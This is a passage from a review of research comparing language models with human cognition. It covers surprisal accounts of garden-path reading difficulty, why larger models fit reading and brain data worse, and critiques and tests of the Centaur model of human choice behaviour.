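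*Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty* (van Schijndel and Linzen, 2021) estimates how much each bit of surprisal slows reading. It uses data from self-paced reading experiments, in which people press a key to reveal each word. In sentences without garden paths, each extra bit of surprisal from a recurrent network trained on Wikipedia slowed readers by about 2 milliseconds in total, spread over the next few words. If surprisal theory is right, the same rate should hold in garden-path sentences.

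The rate did not hold for garden-path sentences. Readers slowed by an average of 15, 22 and 28 milliseconds per word over three words in three types of garden path, and the network predicted significantly smaller delays for all three. It also put the types in the wrong order of difficulty. Van Schijndel and Linzen checked two technical explanations for the small predictions. The network might have been unable to produce very low probabilities, but it often gave ordinary words more than 18 bits of surprisal. It might also have missed the ambiguity, but its predictions for the next part of speech showed that it expected the wrong structure, as people do.

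Huang's team repeated the test with 2,000 readers. Each person saw only four sentences of each type, so that readers would not get used to the structure. In sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", where the girl is the one fed, readers were 202.1 milliseconds slower on the word after "remained" than in the control sentence. GPT-2 predicted a delay of 7.1 milliseconds and a recurrent network predicted 6.6. The measured delays for the two other types were 150.2 and 63.9 milliseconds, but both models predicted about the same difficulty for all three types.

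Changing the conversion rate would not fix the predictions. Readers' delay was about 31 times the predicted delay in the first type and 10 times in the mildest, so any rate that fitted one would miss the other. Keeping the rate at 2 milliseconds per bit would require implausible probabilities. The total delay over three words in the first type was more than 300 milliseconds, so the words would need to be 150 bits more surprising than in the control sentence, or about 10⁴⁵ times less likely. GPT-2's actual difference was about 4 bits.

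Many readers never reached the right interpretation. After sentences like the one about the lamb, only 44% correctly answered whether the girl had fed the lamb, so the delays may include time spent on failed repairs as well as successful ones. Plain grammatical errors, such as "the doctors stops", slowed readers by 57.4 milliseconds, less than all but the mildest effects. No repair makes such a sentence grammatical, so the shorter delay fits the idea that reanalysis causes the longer ones. Huang and colleagues also suggest that readers may have taken the errors for typos and moved on.

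### Can a more human-like model close the gap?

These results count against surprisal theory only if the models' probabilities are close to people's. Readers may slow down in proportion to surprisal but expect the critical word far less than GPT-2's probabilities imply. Researchers have tried several ways of bringing the models' probabilities closer to people's.

*Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) reports that giving extra weight to a word's grammatical unpredictability usually increased the predicted garden-path effects, but they remained far smaller than those in human readers.

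Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested the effect of a limit on memory. A large language model may be able to track several structures at once, while a person can hold only one or two. The team used networks that predict each word from an explicit grammatical analysis, or parse, of the words so far. This let the team vary the number of parses a network kept, from 1 to 1,000, and average each word's probability over them.

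In the example above, suppose the network gives "fell" a probability of 0.0001 under the wrong parse instead of zero. With both parses in memory, the overall probability of "fell" is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0006, which is a surprisal of 10.7 bits. If the network has forgotten the correct parse, the probability is 0.0001, or 13.3 bits. Forgetting the correct parse therefore adds only 2.6 bits, or about 5 milliseconds of predicted reading time.

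The actual networks behaved similarly. Their garden-path effects were largest when they kept roughly 2 to 10 parses, but were always far smaller than the human effects. The gap stayed large even when the researchers removed every correct parse by hand. The networks gave the critical word too much probability under a parse that made it ungrammatical, and limiting the number of parses can't change that. Keeping more parses also improved the fit to ordinary reading, so the memory limit that produced the largest garden-path effects was not the one that best described reading elsewhere.

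Yoshida's team took the opposite approach and asked whether any language model could produce the human delays. They trained GPT-2 further so that the reading times predicted from its surprisal would be closer to those in Huang's data. They then tested it on garden-path sentences with different ambiguous verbs and critical words. The table shows how much of the human delay the smallest version, GPT-2 small, captured.

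| Sentence | Measured delay (Huang and colleagues) | Share captured by GPT-2 small | Share after further training (Yoshida and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | 202.1 ms | 7% | 73% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | 150.2 ms | 15% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | 63.9 ms | 19% | 83% |

The percentages come from Yoshida's own analysis, which excluded reading times above 3 seconds, so they do not correspond exactly to the delays in the second column.

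Further training also improved the models' predictions of reading times in three collections of ordinary text, and the gains from training on one type of garden path partly carried over to the others. But the method could not fit every effect. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", and many researchers think this is because they have to retrieve "the reporter" from memory. The best model trained on such sentences captured 22% of the effect, and most of these models became worse at predicting ordinary reading.

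These models show that surprisal theory can predict most of the human delay from some set of probabilities, but not that readers have those probabilities. The models were trained partly on human reading times, which ordinary language models never receive, and this made them worse at predicting text. On one set of stories, GPT-2 small's average uncertainty rose from the equivalent of choosing among 53 equally likely tokens to choosing among 80. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that if researchers may train a model in any way they like, they can probably construct probabilities to match almost any pattern of difficulty, and no reading experiment could prove the theory wrong. They suggest limiting the models to the kind and amount of text that people encounter, or requiring evidence that the brain represents the competing structures.

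### When readers look back

Self-paced reading combines every source of delay into one number, because readers cannot return to an earlier word. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated these sources by tracking the eyes of 368 people as they read many of the same sentences in full. They compared the recordings with 409 sets of surprisal values from models with different designs and training.

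When a reader's eyes moved forward from the critical word, surprisal largely accounted for the extra time spent on it. Surprisal did not account for how often readers looked back or how long they spent rereading. This was true of all 409 sets of surprisal values, so the failure is unlikely to be specific to one model.

This is some of the best evidence that people and models respond to a word in partly similar ways, since the conversion rate estimated from ordinary sentences predicted about the right delay. But the researchers sorted the trials by what the reader did. Readers who moved on may have already found the right structure or not noticed the problem, and a model's predictions should be most accurate for those readers. The results fit a two-stage account in which predictability determines how long the first pass takes and a separate process handles errors.

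EEG studies also suggest that no single quantity explains all reading difficulty. Garden-path sentences produce a rise in voltage, the P600, about 600 milliseconds after the critical word. Van Schijndel and Linzen note that the size of the P600, unlike that of the N400, has no simple relation to predictability.

It is unclear what the second stage involves. Readers might suppress the failed structure and process the words again in the usual way. Or they might edit the structure they have, in which case the difficulty would depend on how much they have to move. In "When the girl attacked the lamb remained", "the lamb" has to leave one clause and become the subject of another. In "The girl found the lamb remained", it stays inside the part of the sentence that begins with "found", which may be why readers recover more easily. A standard language model does not have to do either, because it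 produces each prediction in a fixed number of steps, however wrong the previous one was.

### Why larger models fit reading times worse

Until about 2020, language models that predicted text better also had surprisal values that fitted reading times better. But from 2022, Byung-Doh Oh, William Schuler and others tested larger transformers and found that surprisal fitted reading times worse as model size increased.

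Oh and Linzen (2026) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that newer models match reading times less well because they predict words that readers do not expect. One of their examples is "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", where the next word is "Tupelo". Many readers have never learned this fact or have forgotten it. Suppose a small model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 0.001, or about 10 bits of surprisal, and a large one gives it 0.5, or 1 bit. At 2 milliseconds per bit, the small model predicts a delay of about 20 milliseconds and the large one a delay of 2. The small model's prediction is closer for a reader who does not know where Elvis was born.

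Oh and Schuler traced much of the problem to nouns and adjectives, which larger models predict more easily than people do. The gap is also wide for proper names. Later work by Oh and colleagues linked the gap to word frequency. Larger models improve most on rare words, presumably because small models already predict common ones well.

Oh and Linzen also plotted how well models of several sizes fit reading times at many points in training. As the models got better at predicting the next word, the fit first improved and then worsened, both in self-paced reading of stories and in eye-tracking of newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler had estimated that the fit was best after about two billion training tokens, which is well over ten times the language that a twelve-year-old has heard.

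Oh and Linzen call the models "superhuman" in two kinds of memory. The first is long-term memory for training text, including facts such as Elvis's birthplace, as well as idioms and famous documents. Further training on biology and physics texts helps a model predict how experts in those fields read, but too much makes its predictions worse again.

The second is short-term memory for the text in front of the model. A transformer has access to thousands of earlier words without any decay. When a passage appears twice, a model can give the repeated words probabilities close to one, but people do not speed up nearly as much as they would if they remembered the passage word for word. People also get lost in sentences like "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and they read the main verb, "ate", more slowly than models' surprisal predicts. Restricting a model to recent words, or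 making it give them more weight, often improves the fit, though not in every study. But a two-token limit made GPT-2 a much poorer match for people's guesses about the podcast.

Knowing more than people do does not prove that a model works differently from them. Someone who knows where Elvis was born will read "Tupelo" faster than someone who does not, though both read in the same way. But a model's perfect access to every earlier word is a difference in how it works, since no human reader has it.

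Oh and Linzen suggest that the mismatch on garden-path sentences may also be a memory problem, because models can consider several structures at once. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this idea and found that it explains only a small part of the mismatch. Solving the memory problems would therefore probably still leave at least one major mismatch.

To make models' long-term memory more like people's, Oh and Linzen recommend training on amounts of text closer to human experience, as teams already do in the yearly BabyLM challenge with 100 million words or fewer. Researchers could also make a model unlearn facts that most readers do not know, or reward it for predicting words close in meaning to the right one, so that a model unsure about Elvis spreads probability across plausible cities. To make short-term memory more like people's, they suggest adding decay or interference between similar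 words to transformers, or returning to recurrent networks, whose running summary cannot hold every earlier word. It is not yet known whether training on the BabyLM texts solves either problem.

Larger models' surprisal also fits brain data worse. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, compared 17 models from three families on two sets of fMRI recordings, one from 78 people listening to stories and the other from the Pereira dataset. In both, the fit got significantly worse as models grew. The evidence from the stories is stronger, because for the Pereira data Lin and Schuler represented a whole sentence by the surprisal of its last word, which is a crude summary. The Pereira trend was also no longer significant when they averaged the recordings across readers.

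### What changes during training

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tracked when the match with people develops during training, which comparing finished models of different sizes cannot show. It studied eight models of the Pythia family, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model as it trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the team tested 34 of these checkpoints on five sets of brain recordings. They held out whole stories or topics for the test, which avoids the leak between neighbouring sentences.

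Brain scores stayed near those of an untrained network for the first 128 million tokens, then rose steeply and peaked at around 8 billion. For the remaining 97% of training they were flat or fell slightly, although the models kept getting better at predicting text. Checkpoints that predicted the next word better had higher brain scores up to about 2 billion tokens, after which the relationship weakened.

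The team also correlated each model's surprisal with how long people took to read each word of a set of stories. Early in training, this correlation rose along with the brain score. Later the two measures were unrelated, and in the larger models they moved in opposite directions. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the models "outgrow" the human language network and come to rely on different mechanisms. This does not follow from the data, since the surprisal of a model that processed words exactly as people do but knew far more would also become a worse match for human reading times.

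They also compared brain scores with the models' scores on two kinds of test. Grammar scores levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, close to where brain scores did, while scores for world knowledge and reasoning kept rising. The team infer that the brain's language regions mainly represent the structure of language, and that other regions handle knowledge and reasoning. This is plausible, but any two abilities that improve quickly and then level off will be correlated across checkpoints. Knowledge of word meanings, for example, may develop over the same period as grammar, and the comparison cannot separate them.

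After 128 million tokens, more language than a fluent twelve-year-old has heard, the Pythia models predicted reading difficulty hardly better than they did with random weights. Hosseini and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model can match brain data well after training on a realistic amount of language for a child, so the amount of text needed depends on the model and how it is trained. But if people and models learned in the same way, a model would not normally need so much more text than a person.

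### Why surprisal and embeddings give opposite results

In several studies, the embeddings of larger models predict brain recordings better, but their surprisal predicts both brain recordings and reading times worse. This difference comes from whether researchers use embeddings or surprisal, not from the type of human data, because Lin and Schuler found that surprisal's fit also declined in fMRI, where researchers using embeddings had reported gains.

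Surprisal is a single number for each word. A regression can multiply all the values by the same rate and allow for delayed effects on later words, but it cannot correct one word's value without changing the others. If a large model gives "Tupelo" 1 bit and readers behave as if it had 10, the error stays in the prediction.

An embedding gives the regression thousands of numbers, and the regression fits a separate weight to each. Some of the numbers may indicate that the word is a place name, that it is rare, or that the passage is about a musician. The regression can use whichever of these help to predict the recording and ignore the information that made "Tupelo" easy to guess. A larger model's extra knowledge therefore does little harm to the fit, and its richer description of the text may improve it. Huang and colleagues argue that this flexibility makes good fits from embeddings hard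 to interpret, since even networks with random weights fit to some degree. Their own test was also harder because they used simple sentences to estimate how much surprisal slows reading and then applied that estimate to difficult ones, whereas brain studies usually fit and test on similar material.

The rise in brain scores with model size may depend on how much of the embedding researchers use. AlKhamissi and colleagues used only 128 units from each model, chosen because they responded more to sentences than to lists of nonwords, and found that size no longer reliably predicted the brain score. Hong's team reduced every embedding to 50 dimensions and found that larger models still had higher brain scores on the podcast recordings. The two teams reduced the embeddings differently and used different recordings, so it is unclear which result is more general.

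The gains from embeddings fit the regularity-capture explanation well, because a better description of the text gives the regression more useful information. We would also expect these gains if larger models represented meaning more as people do, so they do not decide between the two explanations. The decline in surprisal is evidence against one form of the shared-mechanism explanation, in which people and models make the same predictions and better prediction makes a model more human. It is compatible with a weaker form, in which readers also predict words from experience but have less knowledge and poorer memory. The garden-path results are harder to explain with the weaker form, because limiting the number of structures in memory did not produce the human delays.

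Oh and Linzen propose an experiment that could directly test part of the weaker form. Participants would read sentences about real people and places, then report in a questionnaire which facts they already knew. If a large model's surprisal fits reading times well for the facts a reader knows but poorly for the rest, the model's extra knowledge probably causes the poor fit. If the fit is poor even for familiar facts, the model's predictions must differ from the reader's for some other reason.

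## Can a model predict people's choices without modelling how they choose?

The reading studies tested probabilities that models had learned from ordinary text. Researchers can also train a language model on human responses from psychology experiments in which people make hundreds of choices for points or money. Centaur, the best-known model of this kind, predicts choices better than almost all of psychologists' specialised models. Its developers see it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Critics think much of its success comes from patterns in people's sequences of choices, which a model can use without representing the task.

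### How Centaur was built from transcripts

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Many of the experiments are about learning and decision-making. In a typical one, called a multi-armed bandit, people choose repeatedly between options that pay out at different rates, and they have to learn the rates as they go.

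The team rewrote each person's session as one English text, with the instructions first and then every trial in order. In one experiment, people learn which trees grow well in two gardens. The text for each trial describes the tree, names the garden, puts double angle brackets around the key the person pressed, and reports the points that followed.

The team then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, to predict the keys. They did not adjust its 70 billion weights directly. A layer of the model multiplies its input X by a large table of weights W, and the team left W as it was and added a second path through two narrow tables, called low-rank adapters:

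Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here L₁ has only 8 columns, L₂ has only 8 rows, and α sets how much the second path contributes. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million weights, while L₁ and L₂ together hold 131,072. Across the whole model, the adapters increased the number of weights by 0.15%. Centaur therefore keeps nearly everything that Llama learned from text.

During training, Centaur read whole transcripts, but the team counted its errors only on the participants' responses. This stopped it from using capacity to predict the wording of instructions, and encouraged it to use the instructions only so far as they helped to predict the next key.

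### What Centaur predicts

Binz's team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each choice by its surprisal, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the key the person pressed. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without the further training 0.58, and the specialised cognitive models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the choice the person made.

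The cognitive models included prospect theory, which describes how people weigh up gambles, and reinforcement-learning models, which keep an estimate of each option's value and update it after every reward. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment, but the team fitted each of these models with a single set of parameters for everyone. Psychologists usually fit them to each person separately. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that the comparison puts traditional models at a disadvantage.

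The team also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101, three of which are in the table. In the two-step task, each first choice usually leads to the same one of two places but sometimes to the other, and a second choice there may earn a reward. Psychologists use the task to see whether people plan ahead or just repeat what was rewarded last time.

| New experiment | What differed from the training data | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
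|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task | a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three-armed bandit | three options, where the closest training experiment had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | a kind of problem absent from Psych-101 | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The cognitive models had to use parameters fitted to the most similar experiment in Psych-101. In the three-armed bandit, this left the cognitive model barely better than guessing among the three options, which scores 1.10. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also predicted people's response times better than Llama's or the cognitive models' uncertainty did.

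Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as able to "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They treat it as a first step towards a unified theory. When The New York Times (2025) asked Marcel Binz whether Centaur pointed to a new theory of the mind, he said that it didn't yet, "at least not out of the box".

### What past choices give away

People's choices contain regularities that have little to do with the options on offer. Some people tend to repeat their last choice, some tend to alternate, and some favour one key regardless of which option it stands for.

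Suppose people repeat their last choice 75% of the time. A rule that always predicts a repeat will be right about 75% of choices, although it uses nothing about the options, the rewards or the instructions. If the rule gives a repeat a probability of 0.75, and there are two options, its average score is

−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 ≈ 0.56

Now suppose that the 75% is an average over two equal groups, one that repeats 95% of the time and one that repeats 55% of the time. A model that reads the session so far can estimate which group a person belongs to. Its score is then about 0.20 for the first group and 0.69 for the second, which averages 0.44, compared with 0.56 for predicting 75% for everyone. These happen to be the average scores of Centaur and the cognitive models. The numbers in the example are invented, and Psych-101 includes experiments with more than two options, so the match is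 not evidence of how Centaur gets its score. But an improvement of that size can come entirely from estimating people's habits.

Habits are part of human behaviour, so a good model of choice should include them. Past choices also depend on the task. In a bandit experiment, people often repeat a choice because it was rewarded, so a list of someone's choices contains indirect information about the rewards. The dispute is whether Centaur uses patterns in past choices alongside information about the task or instead of it.

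### Removing or falsifying the instructions

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested this by separating the task information in the transcripts from the choices. Centaur still outperformed the specialised cognitive models when the transcripts contained no task information. In other tasks, it underperformed once they removed the choice history. They concluded that much of its advantage comes from how each choice depends on earlier ones.

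Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, used the four tasks in which Centaur had predicted people best, including the one about trees. They changed the transcripts in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of every trial.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output J after the opening angle brackets. Those brackets come before every response, so a model that obeyed would predict J every time.
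- They deleted everything except the keys that the person had pressed.

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and it beat Llama in two. When it was given only the keys, it still beat the cognitive models in two tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate.

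The first test is weaker than it looks. Liu and Ding expected a model that understood the task to fall to chance without instructions. But the record of trials still describes the trees, the gardens and the points, and most readers could work out the task from it. The false instruction was meant to fix this problem. However, the transcript after it shows a person who keeps pressing keys other than J, so anyone predicting the next key should conclude that the person is ignoring the instruction. A fairer test would look only at the first few choices, before the transcript has contradicted the instruction.

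The test with only the keys is harder to explain away because the model could use only their sequence. But in all four tasks, Centaur predicted people significantly better from the full transcript than from any altered version, so it must use more than the sequence. Liu and Ding acknowledge this and add that their results do not invalidate the general approach. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that four tasks do not refute the programme but are enough to "shift the burden of proof".

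Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader version of these tests. They trained smaller language models on Psych-101 with Centaur's method, and removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments in stages. Their new stage kept the layout of each trial but replaced its content with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points". They measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

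share kept = (ln k − score with information removed) / (ln k − score with the full transcript)

where k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the score for guessing. With two options, a model that scores 0.44 on the full transcript and 0.48 on a reduced one has kept (0.69 − 0.48) / (0.69 − 0.44), or about 84%. The table gives the averages over eight models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters.

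| What the model received | Share of the advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| No instructions, and placeholders for the stimuli and feedback | −12% |
| Only the choices and a list of the permitted responses | −26% |

The models lost little when the instructions were removed, which agrees with Liu and Ding's result. But most of their advantage depended on what people had seen and the feedback they had received, and without this information the models did worse than guessing. Oh and Gobet found that choices alone were enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had used, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

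This rules out the claim that the models use only past choices. It does not show how well past choices alone could predict the next one, because a model trained on full transcripts may misinterpret stripped ones. Scores below chance are a sign of this, since a model could score 0% by giving every option the same probability. To measure how much past choices can predict, researchers would have to train a model on the sequence of choices alone.

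Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials in two experiments. Shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions in the first, where people picked the odd one out of three objects and each trial was independent of the others. It did change them in the second, where people chose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. So at least in these experiments, the models used the order of trials only where it mattered.

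### Predicting the next choice and producing a whole session

All the scores so far come from predicting one choice at a time. After each prediction, the model receives the choice the person made, so its mistakes do not build up. A model of how people choose should also be able to take the person's place, making its own choices and continuing from the feedback on them.

A model can predict a person's choices well without modelling how the person chooses. Consider a bandit experiment of 100 trials in which option A gives a reward 80% of the time and option B 20%, until the rates swap after trial 50. Suppose a participant chooses A until trial 55, notices the change and chooses B from then on. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, missing only the switch. If the same rule played the task itself, starting with A, it would choose A on every trial and collect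 about 50 rewards, against about 77 for the participant. A rule that repeats its last choice with a probability of 0.75 would do no better, since it would switch at random about every four trials, regardless of the rewards.

Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on this task 32 times. On average it moved only weakly towards the better option after the swap. In some runs it never changed its choice, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama predicted the choices less well than Centaur but came closer to a normal reversal, so the training that improved Centaur's predictions may have made its behaviour less adaptive. A weakness of this test is that the choices to be predicted came from a reinforcement-learning model, not people.

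Their second test used human data from the horizon task. In each game, the experimenter dictates the first four choices between two options, and the participant then makes either one or six free choices. People with six choices left explore more, because they can still use what they find out. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model. When it played by itself, it did not explore more with six choices left, and its choices did not improve over the six trials as people's do.

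Binz's team had reported the opposite for the same task. They agreed that simulation is a much stronger test than prediction, and had used it in three kinds of experiment. In the horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points per choice against 52.8 for people, and it sought out information to a similar degree. In the two-step task, some simulated participants planned ahead and others repeated choices that had been rewarded, in a mixture similar to that of human participants. Centaur could earn a similar average reward to people and still show a different pattern from trial to trial, so the two teams' results on reward do not conflict. Their results on exploration are harder to reconcile, and the teams measured exploration differently.

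For their third test, Namazova's team used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had not been trained on. People sort cards by colour, shape or number, and have to discover from feedback which rule applies and when it has changed. A specialised model with four parameters predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and its behaviour was more like theirs. Centaur kept using old rules after they had stopped working, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people did.

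Centaur may be a better stand-in for people in tasks where they don't learn from one trial to the next. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that Centaur's simulated choices were useful for discovering theories in a task where people chose between options with several numerical ratings. The paper attributes this partly to the design, since the trials were independent and without feedback. The task was also close to one in Centaur's training data, and the paper advises turning to human participants as an experiment moves further from that data.

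Centaur also lacks some limits that people have. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that it recalls more digits and reacts faster than people can. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that it behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple changes to an experiment because nothing in it imposes basic human constraints. Oh and Linzen found the same problem in reading, where models remember far more of a text than readers do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes a system like Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, which would fit any data with enough statistical regularity.

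### Experiments that the model may have read about

Llama's original training data may also have included information about the experiments, before Binz's team trained it on Psych-101. Articles describe what psychologists found, and some researchers post their raw data online. Psych-101 included only experiments with public data for every trial. Even the experiments held out as new could have been in Llama's original training data, because the magic-carpet, logical-reasoning and three-armed bandit studies came out in 2020, 2021 and 2022, before Llama 3.1 was released in 2024.

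Llama is unlikely to have memorised the transcripts word for word, because Binz's team wrote them for Psych-101. But a model that has read in an article that people explore more when they have more choices left could use this to predict participants in a horizon task, even if nothing in it weighs the value of information. The team cite LogProber, a method for assessing whether test material was in a model's training text. This kind of method is better suited to finding memorised passages than to showing that a model has learned about an effect from articles.

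Llama's training text alone can't explain Centaur's advantage over Llama, because both models learned from it. Centaur's further training might still have improved its use of that text. To rule this out, researchers would need experiments that were unpublished when Llama's training text was collected, and whose results differ from what the literature would suggest.

### How Centaur's developers have responded

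The developers have mostly responded with new data and models. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's study but received no reply before publishing. Binz had earlier told Whalen, in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*, that the research community needed to validate Centaur independently.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of data from 208,021 people. Centaur predicted people better than its base model did on tasks outside its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This counters the objection that it only memorised patterns from particular experiments, though a habit such as repeating choices would also carry over to new experiments. Smaller models may transfer less well. On 18 new experiments from Psych-201, Oh and Gobet found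 that only three of their fourteen trained models beat the best model without such training.

The original Centaur paper also proposed using the model to find what simpler rules miss, which does not require it to work like a mind. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated positive or negative by four experts of differing reliability. The team first tested a rule, suggested by another language model, of picking the product with more positive ratings and letting the most reliable expert break ties. This rule fitted people's choices much worse than Centaur did. In all the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule predicted badly, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. A readable rule that took a weighted average of the two strategies, counting positive ratings and following the more reliable expert, then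 fitted as well as Centaur. Since the new rule uses only the ratings, Centaur's advantage in this experiment probably also came from the ratings rather than from habits.

The most substantial response is CORE, a new model that Binz and Schulz (2026) built from established psychological principles in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*. They now describe Centaur as a black box. CORE takes the same kind of transcript as Centaur, converted into speech sounds, and passes it through a stack of memories. At each step, a memory's contents fade, and it stores only the difference between the new input and what it would have retrieved. How much it stores and forgets depends on the context. CORE has about a hundred-thousandth as many parameters as Centaur and was trained only on experiments, so it cannot have learned about them from articles.

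On new sessions, CORE predicted people better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. This comparison favours CORE, which had learned from other participants in all of the studies, while some were probably new to Centaur. In a fairer comparison, CORE beat a transformer of similar configuration trained on the same data in all 62. Binz and Schulz then had CORE produce whole sessions by itself, as Namazova's team had asked. It reproduced 50 of 67 effects reported in the original studies, including all 11 on exploration. When they reduced the stack to a single memory, it reproduced only 22 and lost most of the effects that depend on learning during the experiment.

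Better prediction still doesn't show that people store and forget as CORE does, and CORE could also learn habits from the sequence of choices. But each part of CORE represents a hypothesis about how people choose, which researchers can test by removing that part. CORE did worst on language and social judgement, where it reproduced 7 of 12 effects. Binz and Schulz think this is because people bring knowledge of language and the world to these tasks that CORE could not learn from experiment transcripts.

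## What if people rely on the statistics of language too?

If people also learn from the statistics of language, the regularities that a model captures may be part of the human mechanism. The useful question is then how much human behaviour those statistics could produce.

### What people learn from patterns in language

The classic evidence is infants' ability to pick made-up words out of unbroken speech. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech made of four invented words, such as "bidaku", in random order and without pauses. The only clue to where a word ended was the transition probability between syllables:

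P(next syllable | this syllable) = frequency of the pair / frequency of this syllable

Inside a word, the probability of the next syllable given the current one was 1, so "bi" was always followed by "da". At the end of a word, the probability fell to about one third, because any of the other three words could follow. Afterwards the infants listened longer to syllable sequences that crossed a word boundary than to the words, so they could tell the two apart.

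Word meaning can also be partly recovered from patterns of use. In 1997 Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais counted how often each word appeared in each of about 30,000 encyclopedia articles, then compressed the counts into about 300 numbers per word, a static embedding much like GloVe's. They used the embeddings to answer 80 synonym questions from an English test for foreign students, picking whichever of the four options had the embedding closest to the target word's. The method got 64% right, about the same as the average applicant to American colleges from a non-English-speaking country.

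That result shows that text contains the information, but a reader might still learn synonyms in some other way. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (Trott, Michaelov and colleagues, 2026) reviews more direct evidence from experiments with invented words. People can learn properties of a new word from the sentences around it, and they learn them more easily when the new concept fits with words they already know. The new word can take on the sensory and motor associations of familiar words that appear in similar sentences, even though the learner has never seen or touched the thing it names.

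### Mental simulation or word order?

Many psychologists think that understanding a word involves partly re-creating the experience of what it refers to, a process they call mental simulation. One piece of evidence is that people respond faster to the pair "attic" and "basement" when "attic" is at the top of the screen than when it is at the bottom. The advantage disappears when the words are side by side. A reader who pictures a house would find the first arrangement easier because it matches the position of the rooms.

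Max Louwerse proposed a complementary explanation in *Embodied relations are encoded in language* (2008). People tend to name the upper thing first, so "attic" usually comes before "basement". People also read from top to bottom, so putting "attic" on top presents the words in their usual order. Louwerse found that word-order frequency had a stronger effect than spatial arrangement on how people judged whether two words were related. Other researchers have replicated this.

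Word order alone would also predict an advantage for "attic basement" when the words are side by side, but the original experiments did not find one. Later work suggests that people use both word order and spatial arrangement, depending on the task. Word order matters most in quick judgements about words, while spatial arrangement matters most when people judge the positions of things in pictures. Spatial arrangement also helps more than word order when people have to remember which word was on top.

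Experience still matters in Louwerse's explanation. Speakers presumably say "attic" first because of how they perceive houses, so the word order partly reflects that perception. A reader or a language model can then learn some of that information from text.

### Using a language model as a baseline

Louwerse had to think of a statistic that might explain a given effect. With a language model, researchers can run a similar check on almost any experiment that uses words. Trott and Michaelov's team call the model's performance a distributional baseline, an estimate of how much of a human effect language statistics alone could produce.

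The researchers give the model the same sentences as the participants and record a measure such as surprisal. They then compare two regressions:

reduced: human response ~ surprisal

full: human response ~ surprisal + experimental condition

If the full regression predicts people's responses significantly better, the condition affects people in a way that the model's probabilities do not capture. If the full regression does not predict them significantly better, language statistics are enough to produce the effect. This check only makes sense if the experiment uses language and the researchers want to attribute the effect to something else, such as physical experience or an innate ability.

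The model's probabilities must account for the whole effect in people's responses, not just differ between conditions in the same direction. Trott and Michaelov's team point out that a solar cell responds to changes in brightness but is a poor model of the eye. Some critics think this requirement is too strict, since no model has had the same exposure to language as the participants. The team reply that models sometimes meet it. In EEG studies, surprisal has fully accounted for the effects on the N400 of how often people guess a word, how plausible it is, and how closely it relates to its context.

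They also argue that a model's quirks will distort the result only if they vary systematically with the condition, but random error can distort it too. Suppose that expectations learned from language entirely determine people's responses, that the condition raises those expectations by one unit, and that the model measures them with random errors as large as the variation between sentences in the same condition. The regression will then attribute half a unit to the condition, although the whole effect came from language. A leftover effect of condition is therefore weaker evidence for a further mechanism when the model is a poor measure of what readers expect.

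### Reasoning about what someone else believes

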